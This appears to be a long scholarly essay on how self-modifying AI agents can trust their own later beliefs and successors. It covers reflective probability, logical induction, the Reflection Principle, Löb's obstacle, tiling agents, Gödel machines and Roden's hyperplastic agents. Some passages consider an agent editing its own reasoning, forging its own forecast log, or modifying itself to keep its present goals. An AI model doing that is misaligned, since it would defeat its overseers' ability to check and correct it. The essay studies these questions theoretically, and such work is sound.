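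Either way there is a contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round it, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They require the agent to know its probabilities only to within any chosen margin. For every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

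The agent can now give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But the scheme doesn't require it to be certain which side of a boundary its probability is on when the probability is right at that boundary. So the agent can be half confident that its probability for G is below 0.5, which is the same as giving G a probability of 0.5.

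Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with a sentence that sets the threshold at 30 per cent. The agent would think there was about a 30 per cent chance that the probability it gave the sentence was very slightly under the threshold, and a 70 per cent chance that it was very slightly over. A comment under the post compares this to programming, where sensible people never rely on an exact comparison of two decimal numbers. The agent avoids the paradox by giving up only a little precision. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, and MIRI calls the new result a loophole in his theorem, because a language can contain its own probability function.

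The proof that such probabilities exist uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the proof for reflective oracles. Yudkowsky admits that the proof gives no way to compute these probabilities.

Catrin Campbell-Moore proposes a different repair in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. She argues that introspection principles need a truth predicate, so that the agent is certain of a claim about its own probabilities if the claim is true in a special technical sense. The principle then doesn't require the agent to be certain of a paradoxical claim that isn't true in that sense.

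An agent that knows its own probabilities in Christiano's way can still make bad decisions. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gives an example with a sentence, H, equivalent to "the agent's probability for H is below 0.1", so that the agent gives H a probability of 0.1. The agent can take 5 for certain, or it can take a risky option that pays 10 if H is false and nothing if H is true. The risky option seems much better, since its expected payoff is 9. But the agent might be almost certain that it will take the 5, and might think that H would probably be true if it took the risk. It would then value the risky option at less than 5 and take the 5, as it predicted. Its beliefs about itself would be accurate and consistent with the scheme, but they would lead it to a bad choice.

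### Beliefs as prices

Real agents also don't know everything that follows from what they know, although ordinary probability theory assumes they do. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone wondering whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that wonders what a new design will do when it runs is uncertain in the same way, since the answer is a matter of calculation.

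Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm for such uncertainty that treats probabilities as prices in a market.

1. Each sentence φ has a share that pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
2. On day *n*, the algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each share. This price is its probability for φ.
3. In the background, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.
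4. Traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader is any strategy that an efficient program can carry out, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
5. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

A logical inductor is an algorithm whose prices no such trader can exploit. Suppose an algorithm kept setting a price of 30 cents for the claim that the *n*th digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader could sell a share every day and make an average of 20 cents per share. To avoid this, the algorithm has to lower its price to about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

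Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and can be computed. The traders must respond continuously to prices, so a small change in a price never causes a sudden jump in what they buy. This continuity ensures that there are prices that still hold once their effects on the traders are included, as with the forecast that affects whether Ana goes to the party. Each day, the algorithm finds prices at which the traders, taken together, can gain next to nothing.

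### What a logical inductor knows about itself

Some of the shares are for sentences about the prices themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price these correctly. Take any sequence of sentences φₙ and intervals from *a*ₙ to *b*ₙ that an efficient program can list, and any efficiently listed margins δₙ that shrink towards zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

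- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies inside the interval by more than δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval by at least δₙ, then Pₙ("*a*ₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < *b*ₙ") < εₙ.

The algorithm becomes almost certain which claims about its own probabilities are true and which are false, except where a probability is too close to the edge of the interval. This is much like Christiano's scheme, except that the probabilities can be computed.

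It handles the paradox in a similar way. For each day *n*, let χₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.5". If the price of χₙ stayed around 40 cents, the sentences would all be true, and a trader could buy shares worth a dollar for 40 cents each. If the price stayed around 60 cents, the sentences would all be false, and a trader could sell worthless shares for 60 cents. So the price has to approach 50 cents:

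Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.5 as *n* grows.

On any given day the price is either below 50 cents or not, so χₙ is either true or false, but no efficient trader can make unlimited money by guessing which. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that at ten tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. If you became sure that you would, your confidence would have to fall, and if you became sure that you wouldn't, it would have to rise. You would end up giving the claim a probability very close to 80 per cent, not quite sure whether the scanner would find it true.

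### Trusting one's later thoughts

An agent that plans ahead also needs beliefs about its later beliefs. If a detective knows that tomorrow she will find evidence that convinces her Miss Scarlet was the murderer, she should already be convinced today. Logical inductors meet a similar condition. Let *m* be a later day that depends on *n* in a way that is easy to compute, and let Eₙ be the value that the algorithm expects on day *n*. Then, with an error that vanishes as *n* grows:

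Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

This is a weak kind of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to find out later whether φ is true, but also expects to react insanely by becoming certain of the opposite. The average probability it expects to give φ later is still 0.5, so it meets the condition, although it plainly doesn't trust itself.

Real trust would mean that if the reasoner learned it would later give φ a probability above *p*, it would now give φ at least *p*. Even a good reasoner can't do this for every sentence. Let φ be equivalent to "I will later give φ a probability below *p*". If the reasoner learns that its later probability will be above *p*, it knows φ is false and should now give it a probability of 0. It does better than its later self because it knows exactly what its later self will think.

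The self-trust theorem therefore blurs the condition. Let *w* be a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) passes through a narrow band at *p*ₙ, and let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it isn't. Then:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × *w*) ≳ *p*ₙ × Eₙ(*w*),

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as *n* grows". Dividing both sides by Eₙ(*w*) gives the reading in words: on the supposition that it will later give φₙ a probability of roughly *p*ₙ or more, the algorithm now gives φₙ at least about *p*ₙ. The insane reasoner fails this test.

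These results give little help to an agent that plans to edit itself on a particular day, because they hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that the known bounds on how long convergence takes are poor. An algorithm could set absurd prices for its first million days and still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited amount of money in that time. So the theorems guarantee nothing about what the algorithm believes on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm also uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions.

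The theorems also assume that the algorithm stays the same. Pₘ is the price that the present algorithm will set after more time and more proofs. If someone replaces the algorithm before then, its trust in Pₘ is trust in what it would have believed without the change. Since each version of the agent determines the next, one could treat the agent and all its future edits as a single program. But the theorems apply to this program only if no efficient trader could exploit it despite the edits, and the agent would need to find out whether that is true.

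### The Reflection Principle

Philosophers had been arguing about trust in one's later beliefs long before logical induction. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for everyone, whatever algorithm they run on. Let P₀ be a person's present degrees of belief, or credences, and P₁ her credences at some later time. The Reflection Principle requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r*.

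Ana should be 70 per cent confident now of rain on Friday, on the supposition that she will be 70 per cent confident of it tomorrow. If she isn't sure how confident she will be tomorrow, her confidence now should be the average of the levels she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Van Fraassen supports the principle with an argument about betting. Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that her credence in rain will be 0.9 tomorrow. Her current credence in rain, conditional on her having that credence tomorrow, is only 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows.

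1. Today he buys from her, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. They agree to cancel this deal if her credence tomorrow is not 0.9.
2. Today he also sells her, for 15p, a ticket that pays 30p if her credence tomorrow is 0.9.
3. If her credence tomorrow is 0.9, he sells her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, for 90p.

If Ana's credence does go to 0.9, the two rain tickets cancel out. She has sold one for 60p and bought the other for 90p, so she loses 30p on them and wins back only 15p from the side bet. If her credence turns out to be anything else, the first deal is cancelled and she loses the 15p she paid for the side bet. She loses 15p either way, though each deal seemed fair to her when she made it. The bookmaker could not have guaranteed this loss if Ana had followed the Reflection Principle.

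He also has an argument that doesn't involve money. He thinks that stating a credence is something like making a promise, and that people who won't stand behind their own future opinions resemble people who say "I promise to come, but I don't expect that I will". But as with Moran's commitments, a person can stand behind an opinion now and still foresee that something other than evidence will change it.

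### The pill

Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.1 to rain in Lima on Friday. She knows that at noon she will take a pill that raises her credence to 0.9. The pill has no connection with the weather and gives her no evidence about it. Since she is certain that her later credence will be 0.9, supposing it makes no difference to what she thinks now:

P₀(rain) = P₀(rain | P₁(rain) = 0.9) = 0.9.

So even before she takes the pill, the Reflection Principle requires her to be 90 per cent confident of rain. But it seems sensible for her to stay at 10 per cent, because nothing she knows about Lima has changed.

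The bookmaker can buy a £1 rain ticket from Ana for 10p in the morning and sell it back to her for 90p in the afternoon, so she loses 80p whatever the weather. She could prevent this by adopting the credence of 0.9 at breakfast, but then she would be wrong about the rain and willing to pay 90p for a ticket that, on all her evidence, is worth 10p.

David Christensen used cases of this kind against van Fraassen in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991). He compares the person before and after the change to a married couple. If a wife thinks the chance of rain is 0.1 and her husband thinks it is 0.9, a bookmaker can buy a bet that pays £1 if it rains from her for 10p and sell the same bet to him for 90p, so the couple loses 80p. Nobody concludes that she should adopt his opinion. The loss shows that they disagree, but it doesn't show that either is irrational. I find this convincing for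 the pill, because Ana in the morning has no more reason to defer to Ana in the afternoon than the wife has to defer to her husband.

Forgetting causes the same problem without any drugs. In an example from William Talbott, someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of what she had for dinner. A year later she will have forgotten, and the probability she gives to having eaten spaghetti on that date will match how often she eats it. If that is 0.1, the Reflection Principle would require her to give it a probability of 0.1 now, when she has just eaten it.

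### Restricting the principle

One response is to keep the Reflection Principle only for people who expect to learn in the right way. The standard account of learning is conditionalisation. When someone learns E, her new credence in A should equal her previous credence in A given E. The principle follows if Ana knows her present credences and is certain that she will learn only truths and conditionalise on them. Supposing that her later credence in rain will be 0.7 then amounts to supposing that she will learn one of the pieces of evidence that make rain 70 per cent likely by her present standards. Rain is 70 per cent likely whichever piece she learns, so it is 70 per cent likely on the supposition as a whole.

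Rachael Briggs, in "Distorted Reflection" (2009), gives a more general version that also applies to people who doubt themselves:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − D.

Here D corrects for distortion by measuring how far the person expects her later credence to depart, on average, from the one she would reach by conditionalising on true evidence. If she expects no distortion, D is zero and the formula is van Fraassen's. For the pill, D is 0.8, so Ana's present credence is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, as it should be. Briggs also distinguishes bets that reveal a conflict in someone's present opinions from bets that exploit her reasonable doubts about her future ones. The bookmaker's bets on the pill are of the second kind, so the profit from them doesn't count against Ana's judgment this morning.

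### Learning or tampering

Briggs's formula is only as useful as the agent's estimate of D. As an invented example, suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.1 to rain in Lima and wonders what to think if its credence turns out to be 0.9 tomorrow. It might have seen a good forecast, or an edit might have raised its confidence for reasons unconnected with the weather. If *t* is the probability that an edit was responsible, given that the credence is 0.9, then

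P₀(rain | P₁(rain) = 0.9) = 0.9(1 − *t*) + 0.1*t* = 0.9 − 0.8*t*.

At *t* = 0 the agent should defer completely, and at *t* = 1 it should ignore its later opinion.

Even a small risk of tampering can make *t* large. An agent that learns properly expects its credence to stay at 0.1 on average. So the chance that learning will take it to 0.9 can't be more than one in nine, because otherwise the average would be above 0.1. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a faulty edit will push the credence to 0.9. The chance of getting there by learning is then at most 0.95 × 1/9, or about 0.106, which makes *t* at least 0.05/0.156, or about 0.32. If the agent supposes that its credence will be 0.9, it should therefore give rain a probability of no more than about 0.64. In general, the more surprising the later opinion is, the more the agent should suspect an edit.

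An agent learns when it copies a reliable weather record into its memory, but raising its own confidence in rain is the same as taking the pill. An edit that changes how the agent reasons is harder to classify. If the agent uses a new method to reach 0.9 confidence in rain from the old evidence, the change looks like distortion by the standard of conditionalisation. But that standard is too strict for any agent with limited time to think, since a person who works out a proof learns something without new evidence. The self-trust theorem allows for this sort of learning, but only when the extra thinking uses the same algorithm.

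The agent might judge a new method by its record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare how their algorithm learns to the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. Ramanujan produces theorems by methods that aren't rigorous, and Hardy slowly checks them. Once enough of them have turned out to be true, Hardy trusts new ones whose proofs are far beyond him. An agent could trust its later opinions on the same grounds, even without understanding how it would reach them.

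Hardy's trust is reasonable partly because Ramanujan's methods don't change without warning and partly because Ramanujan can't alter Hardy's notes or standards of proof. An agent that can rewrite any part of itself has neither assurance. One edit could change how it forms opinions, its log of how they turned out, and the standards by which it reads the log. If it then found that it was 90 per cent confident of rain and had a record of excellent forecasts, it might be unable to tell whether it had learned something or had taken the pill and forged the record. It could protect itself by keeping a copy of the log, and some means of checking it, somewhere it can't edit.

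## How can an agent trust a successor whose decisions it cannot foresee?

Hardy could check Ramanujan's theorems one by one before he came to rely on them. An agent about to replace itself with a better reasoner can't check its successor's decisions this way, because the successor hasn't made any yet. It also can't predict all of those decisions. If it could, it would already reason as well as the successor and would gain little from the change.

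### Deep Blue's programmers

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves in their heads, because anyone who could do that could have beaten Kasparov by playing the same moves. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game. Yudkowsky points out in *Vingean reflection* that this gave them good grounds for a more abstract belief, that Deep Blue was trying to win and would go about it effectively.

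He calls reasoning about a thinker, possibly oneself, whose exact decisions one can't predict "Vingean reflection", after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. A chess player reasons this way when she wonders whether to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, or she wouldn't need the minute, but she expects the thinking to help her win. If she expected it to hurt her chances, she should move at once.

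The practical motive in MIRI's *New report* (2015) is that artificial agents able to improve themselves might far surpass human intelligence. Much would then depend on how the first of these agents reasoned about later versions.

An agent that can't predict specific decisions, such as "my successor will move the knight", has to base its approval on a general claim, such as "whatever my successor does, it will have a good reason to do it". Most early work on the problem made "good reason" exact by requiring a mathematical proof, but Löb's theorem, published in 1955, was an obstacle to this approach.

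### Löb's theorem

Let T be a system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for elementary arithmetic. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability in such a system, and Leon Henkin asked what happens with a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb's answer was more general than the question:

If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

So T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can also prove A itself, which makes the assurance unnecessary. To see why, suppose that T proves this implication. Gödel's diagonal method gives a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves L, then A".

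1. Suppose for a moment that T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then A".
2. Whenever T proves something, T can also prove that it does, by checking the proof. So T proves "T proves L".
3. From these two, T proves A.
4. T can follow the reasoning so far, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves A".
5. By assumption, T proves "if T proves A, then A". Hence it proves "if T proves L, then A".
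6. But that is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and also proves that it does.
7. From the last two steps, T proves A.

If A is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system able to prove that it never proves "0 = 1" will also prove "0 = 1", and so is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

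Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two components. A clever but untrusted component suggests actions, each with a proof attached. A simple component checks the proof, and if it finds a mistake, the agent takes a safe default action instead.

Suppose such an agent is sailing a ship round the world, and its default is to stop and wait. It makes any other manoeuvre only if it has proved in T that doing so is, in expectation, at least as good as stopping. The agent considers installing a successor that finds proofs faster but has the same goal, default and proof checker for T. It might reason as follows.

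1. The successor's program shows that, in any situation, it will either stop or make a manoeuvre that T proves to be at least as good as stopping.
2. If it stops, it does exactly as well as stopping.
3. If it makes a manoeuvre, T proves that the manoeuvre is at least as good as stopping.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so the manoeuvre really is at least as good.
5. Either way, the successor does at least as well as stopping, so installing it is safe.

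The agent's designers presumably relied on an argument like this when they built it. They believed that T's theorems were true, so they let the agent act on them. But the agent has to carry out the argument inside T, and there it cannot complete step 4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that all its proofs about manoeuvres are correct only if it already proves that every manoeuvre in every situation, including steering onto the rocks, is at least as good as stopping.

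The agent's difficulty, which I call Löb's obstacle, is with trusting proofs it hasn't seen, and a successor worth building will produce many of those. If shown the successor's proof that turning north was safe, the agent could check it and agree. The failure has nothing to do with the successor's cleverness, since the agent couldn't approve an exact copy of itself either.

A simple fix is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axioms about T₆ that step 4 needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can approve no further successors by this argument.

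Starting with a higher *n* only postpones this. Even an agent whose system trusted every Tₙ would have to choose a particular *n* for its successor, and the countdown would begin from there. Later versions would lose only the ability to trust their successors. They would be no worse at sailing, since they would all still have the whole of ZFC.

### Putting it off for ever

One could instead write a system with an axiom that its own proofs are correct, but the system would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how it would go wrong in practice. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody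 ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC avoids it, because Löb's obstacle prevents the agent from justifying the delay, and so it presses the button. A good solution to the obstacle must therefore let an agent trust later proofs to some extent, but not enough to justify the delay. Switching from proofs to probabilities doesn't by itself avoid the paradox. The scheme of Christiano and his colleagues, in which an agent knows its own probabilities almost exactly, faces nearly the same paradox.

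Fallenstein found an endless sequence of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, that prove only truths. Each system trusts the next one about claims that something holds at every step, where a computer can check each step, such as "at every hour of the voyage, the ship is afloat". "Somebody will eventually press the button" is not a claim of this kind, because no check at a particular hour could refute it.

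An agent also needs to compare plans by their total results over an endless future. Fallenstein and Soares make this comparison checkable hour by hour by giving later hours less weight, so that all the weights add up to a finite total. A plan is then at least as good as stopping if, at every hour, its results so far plus the best possible results from then on would at least match whatever stopping could have achieved by any hour. A plan to put off pressing the button for ever would eventually fail this test.

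The drawbacks are that the agent must have a computable model of the world, can pass on only claims of the permitted form, and must switch to the next system on the list whenever it rewrites itself. Fallenstein and Soares regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

In a 2013 draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described Löb's obstacle and called agents that can approve an unlimited series of similar successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, reports that the draft contains two constructions of such a series in which no agent's power to prove things falls below a set level. He calls them clever but thinks they have a nonstandard flavour, which he suspects is unavoidable.

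### Acting on a claim without asserting it

Weaver begins with a more modest kind of trust. A machine is allowed to take some action once it has established a claim A, and it builds an assistant to look for proofs. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable but can't infer A from this. It therefore has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

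Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A would only partly solve the problem. The machine might prove only that either A is true or A is provable. It should then be able to act, since A follows either way, but it has proved neither "A" nor "A is provable". General claims raise a similar problem. The machine might know that it could prove a claim for each individual number, yet be unable to prove that the claim holds for all numbers.

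Weaver's own remedy uses assertibility. A claim is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The machine may always infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general principle that lets it infer A from "A is assertible". Such a principle would mean accepting every justification at once, including those that relied on the principle. With this restriction, and without the usual assumption that every claim about assertibility is either true or false, the machine's system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that whatever the machine may do on the basis of A, it may also do on the basis of "A is assertible".

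This handles the case where the machine knows that A is either true or provable, but not which. A is assertible either way, so the machine can act. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" doesn't make the system inconsistent. The system can refute it, but deriving a contradiction would require inferring that a sentence is true because it is assertible, and the system lacks that rule. Weaver proves that if the machine's starting axioms are true of the numbers, the system will never prove a false statement of arithmetic, or prove that one is assertible.

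The drawback is that the machine never concludes that its assistant is right. It trusts the assistant only by following a rule for acting, which the designers have to believe is safe. The machine is a little like Nick, who throws salt over his shoulder but won't say that spilling it brings bad luck, though the machine has much better grounds for what it does.

Approving a successor is harder, because the machine must approve in advance every action the successor might take. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, which turns it back into an assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean making part of its own program impossible for it to change.

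If the successor must act, he offers a construction with an infinite list of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one greater than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its goal is assertibly assertible, with κ₁ repetitions. Its successor needs a proof with κ₂ repetitions, and the difference of one lets the first agent trust it. If the constants were ordinary numbers, they would eventually reach zero, just as the agent with T₇ ran out of systems. No ordinary numbers fit the whole list, but some fit any finite part of it, so the axioms produce no contradiction. The agents can go on approving successors because none of them can work out how far its constant is from zero.

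Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, but it is unclear how much this should reassure anyone. His derivation also seems to let each agent pursue the goal just by activating the next one, and a chain of agents that did this forever would be much like the agent that never presses its button.

### Löb's theorem for beliefs

Löb's theorem also applies to agents that never write formal proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions under which the theorem holds for belief.

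- The agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, like L above.
- If it believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, it believes the other.
- If it believes something, it believes that it does.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

KD45, perhaps the most widely used logic of belief, includes all of these except self-reference. It also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If we add self-reference, a problem follows in four steps.

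1. By the axiom, the agent doesn't believe any contradiction.
2. So "if the agent believes this contradiction, the contradiction is true" holds trivially, because the "if" part is false.
3. The agent believes what its logic proves, so it believes this.
4. By Löb's theorem for belief, it believes the contradiction.

Unlike Bolander's proof against perfect introspection, this argument doesn't require the agent to notice what it doesn't believe. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, also fails, because it has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows everything, which is absurd.

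Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with relaxed axioms. He won't rule out self-reference, because people can reason about self-referential sentences, and he isn't prepared to defend dropping the axiom that whatever is known is true. Every ordinary logic of this family includes the rules about implication and about what the logic proves. That points to giving up the third condition on the list, which would mean that an agent could believe something without believing that it does. This seems a small loss for an agent that has to question itself after every edit. But it doesn't yet provide a method for approving successors, since a logic can avoid contradiction without giving the agent any reason to trust them.

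Löb's theorem can sometimes supply such a reason. Ahrenbach cites work on programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So the proof system they share can prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both do", and by Löb's theorem it proves that both do. Each program can rely on the other because the claim concerns one particular act, which their code makes them perform if they find a proof.

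### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. This definition is undemanding because it depends on which modifications are available. An agent that expected its successor to do badly, but could see no change that would help, would still count as trusting it.

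Demski and colleagues' agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan in advance, with a response for every situation. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, a plan that includes rewriting itself can't beat one that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything beforehand never has to trust a decision it didn't foresee.

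In the other version, the agent decides case by case and knows only that its later choices will come from the same rule. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions. Each modification may change only one response to one observation, and can't lead to further modifications. The theorem also excludes cases where the agent is at odds with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again, even though it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand to always press green.

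Demski and colleagues are most troubled by the assumption that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to play well, but they couldn't have put a value on its twentieth move in advance. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption to allow an error that shrinks, on average, as the agent learns.

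Learning also has limits, because an agent that makes a permanent change will never have seen all of its consequences. The self-trust of logical inductors doesn't remove this difficulty, because their early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent acts on what its early self would have wanted.

### Checking each change

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is better than carrying on without it. It may change any part of its program, including the part that searches for proofs. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces Löb's obstacle, since it can't prove that a successor with the same proof system would be reliable.

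They also find a problem with how the machine evaluates its present self. To show that a change is better than no change, the machine must prove something about what it will do if it stays as it is. But it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so the machine can't prove that it won't later approve some arbitrary policy, which could by luck be the best one. It therefore can't prove that any change would do strictly better.

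Computer scientists have recently returned to the idea of checking self-modifications, with less ambitious aims. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that every modification come with a proof, which a small, trusted "gate" would check. Nobody would have to trust the source of the modification, which could be a person, a search program or a language model.

Amin has built an example from a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level can change the rules of the level below it. One proposed change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that "2 3 4" means 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate accepts this change because a proof shows that it only adds to what the language could already do, so 1 + 2 is still 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

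The gate avoids Löb's obstacle because it checks one finished proof at a time, much as Weaver's machine reads its assistant's proof line by line, and needn't accept any general claim about proofs it hasn't checked. Changing the gate itself is harder. In Amin's tower, only the gate one level up can approve such a change. If the upper gate required a proof that everything the new gate accepts is safe, and the two used equally strong proof systems, Löb's obstacle would seem to return. Amin doesn't discuss Löb's theorem, but lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

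Other researchers settle for evidence. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) approximates an ideal self-improving machine with coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier agents of this type favoured modifications that scored well on programming tests, on the assumption that a version that does well now will also make good modifications later. Test scores are only indirect evidence for this assumption, which is a form of trust in a successor.

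*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an architecture in which each modification must pass a statistical test, with the total allowance for error fixed in advance. The agent can modify only a small add-on and the software around its main model, which stays frozen. The tests can therefore only select among kinds of behaviour that the frozen model can already produce. An agent with a protected part like this is not hyperplastic in Roden's sense.

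### Aims instead of moves

The agent on the ship described its successor by what it aims at, what it accepts as a reason, and what it does unless it has a good reason to do otherwise. It did not mention the successor's voltages or predict which way it would turn in the next storm. Ana's colleague predicted her departure in a similar way, without knowing which door she would use. If her usual bus didn't come, he would expect her to find another way to the hospital.

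Belief and desire concepts may therefore be most useful where detailed prediction fails. Someone who could calculate all Deep Blue's moves wouldn't need to think of it as trying to win, though that might still be a convenient summary. A self-modifying agent that creates better reasoners will often be in the same position as Deep Blue's programmers, who couldn't predict its moves. This makes it harder to accept Roden's claim that such an agent would have no use for the concepts. An agent may be unable to predict most of what its successor will believe, but still have good reason to expect that the successor will want the voyage to succeed and will act on good evidence.

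Roden could answer that these agents don't need the concept of desire, because the ship's agent could just say that module G will still rank the manoeuvres. This works as long as G stays the same. But if the successor stores its goal in a different notation and on different hardware, the agent has to ask whether the new module ranks manoeuvres by the same standard, and it can't find out by comparing the wiring. It needs some idea of what both modules are for, which is close to the idea of two people wanting the same thing.

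### A goal that someone can point to

All these methods assume that the successor's goals, beliefs or standards are written in a part of it that the agent can find and read. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory. Demski and colleagues represent an agent's behaviour as a table of observations and responses. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the rules it used to score positions.

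Roden, an anti-reductionist, denies that an agent can always find such a part. Nobody can open Ana's skull, point to her desire to see her brother, and prove that she will leave work only if that desire moves her to. If a self-modifying agent is like Ana, it can't take the first step of the argument on the ship, which is to learn from the successor's program what the successor will accept as a reason. The theorems don't refute Roden, because they assume the kind of knowledge he thinks the agent would lack.

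Fallenstein and Soares's model includes a probability that the successor will stop behaving as an agent that observes something and then chooses an action, in which case the rest of the calculation doesn't apply. This probability might be tiny for a minor change to a well-understood program, but Roden's agent, facing a drastic edit, might have no idea how large it is.

The agent could avoid the problem by considering only successors whose goals it can read, but this would rule out any whose goals are not stored in a distinct place. It would also have to check that the part labelled "goal" actually controls what the successor does. Whether an agent would accept this restriction depends partly on whether it cares about keeping its present goals.

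## Could an agent rewrite any part of itself and remain an agent?

By definition, a hyperplastic agent remains an agent after every change it makes and keeps the same power to change itself. Nobody has shown that anything could meet this definition. In *Nietzschean Hyperagents* (2025), Roden answers three arguments that nothing could. One argument, that a thing nobody could interpret would not be an agent, depends on how people recognise agents. The other two are that the agent might destroy itself through its own changes, and that avoiding this might take more computation than it could ever perform.

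### Tinkering without a plan

Roden calls the first of these objections "self-ruin". The argument is that any agent with a body would fall apart if it modified itself massively without a rational plan. Roden's agent is arational and can't carry out rational plans, so it would fall apart.

Roden's answer is that the agent's method of choosing edits only has to be reliable, as a map is, and not rational.

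The immune system supports this point, since it kills bacteria and mostly spares the body's own cells without deliberating. But natural selection shaped the immune system over a very long time, as animals in which it worked badly died. A hyperplastic agent that adopts an untried design has no such history to make the design reliable. A self-model also stays reliable only if something corrects it when the agent changes, and a single edit might change the agent, its self-model and the process that corrects the model. Roden himself says that producing reliable self-models would not be trivial.

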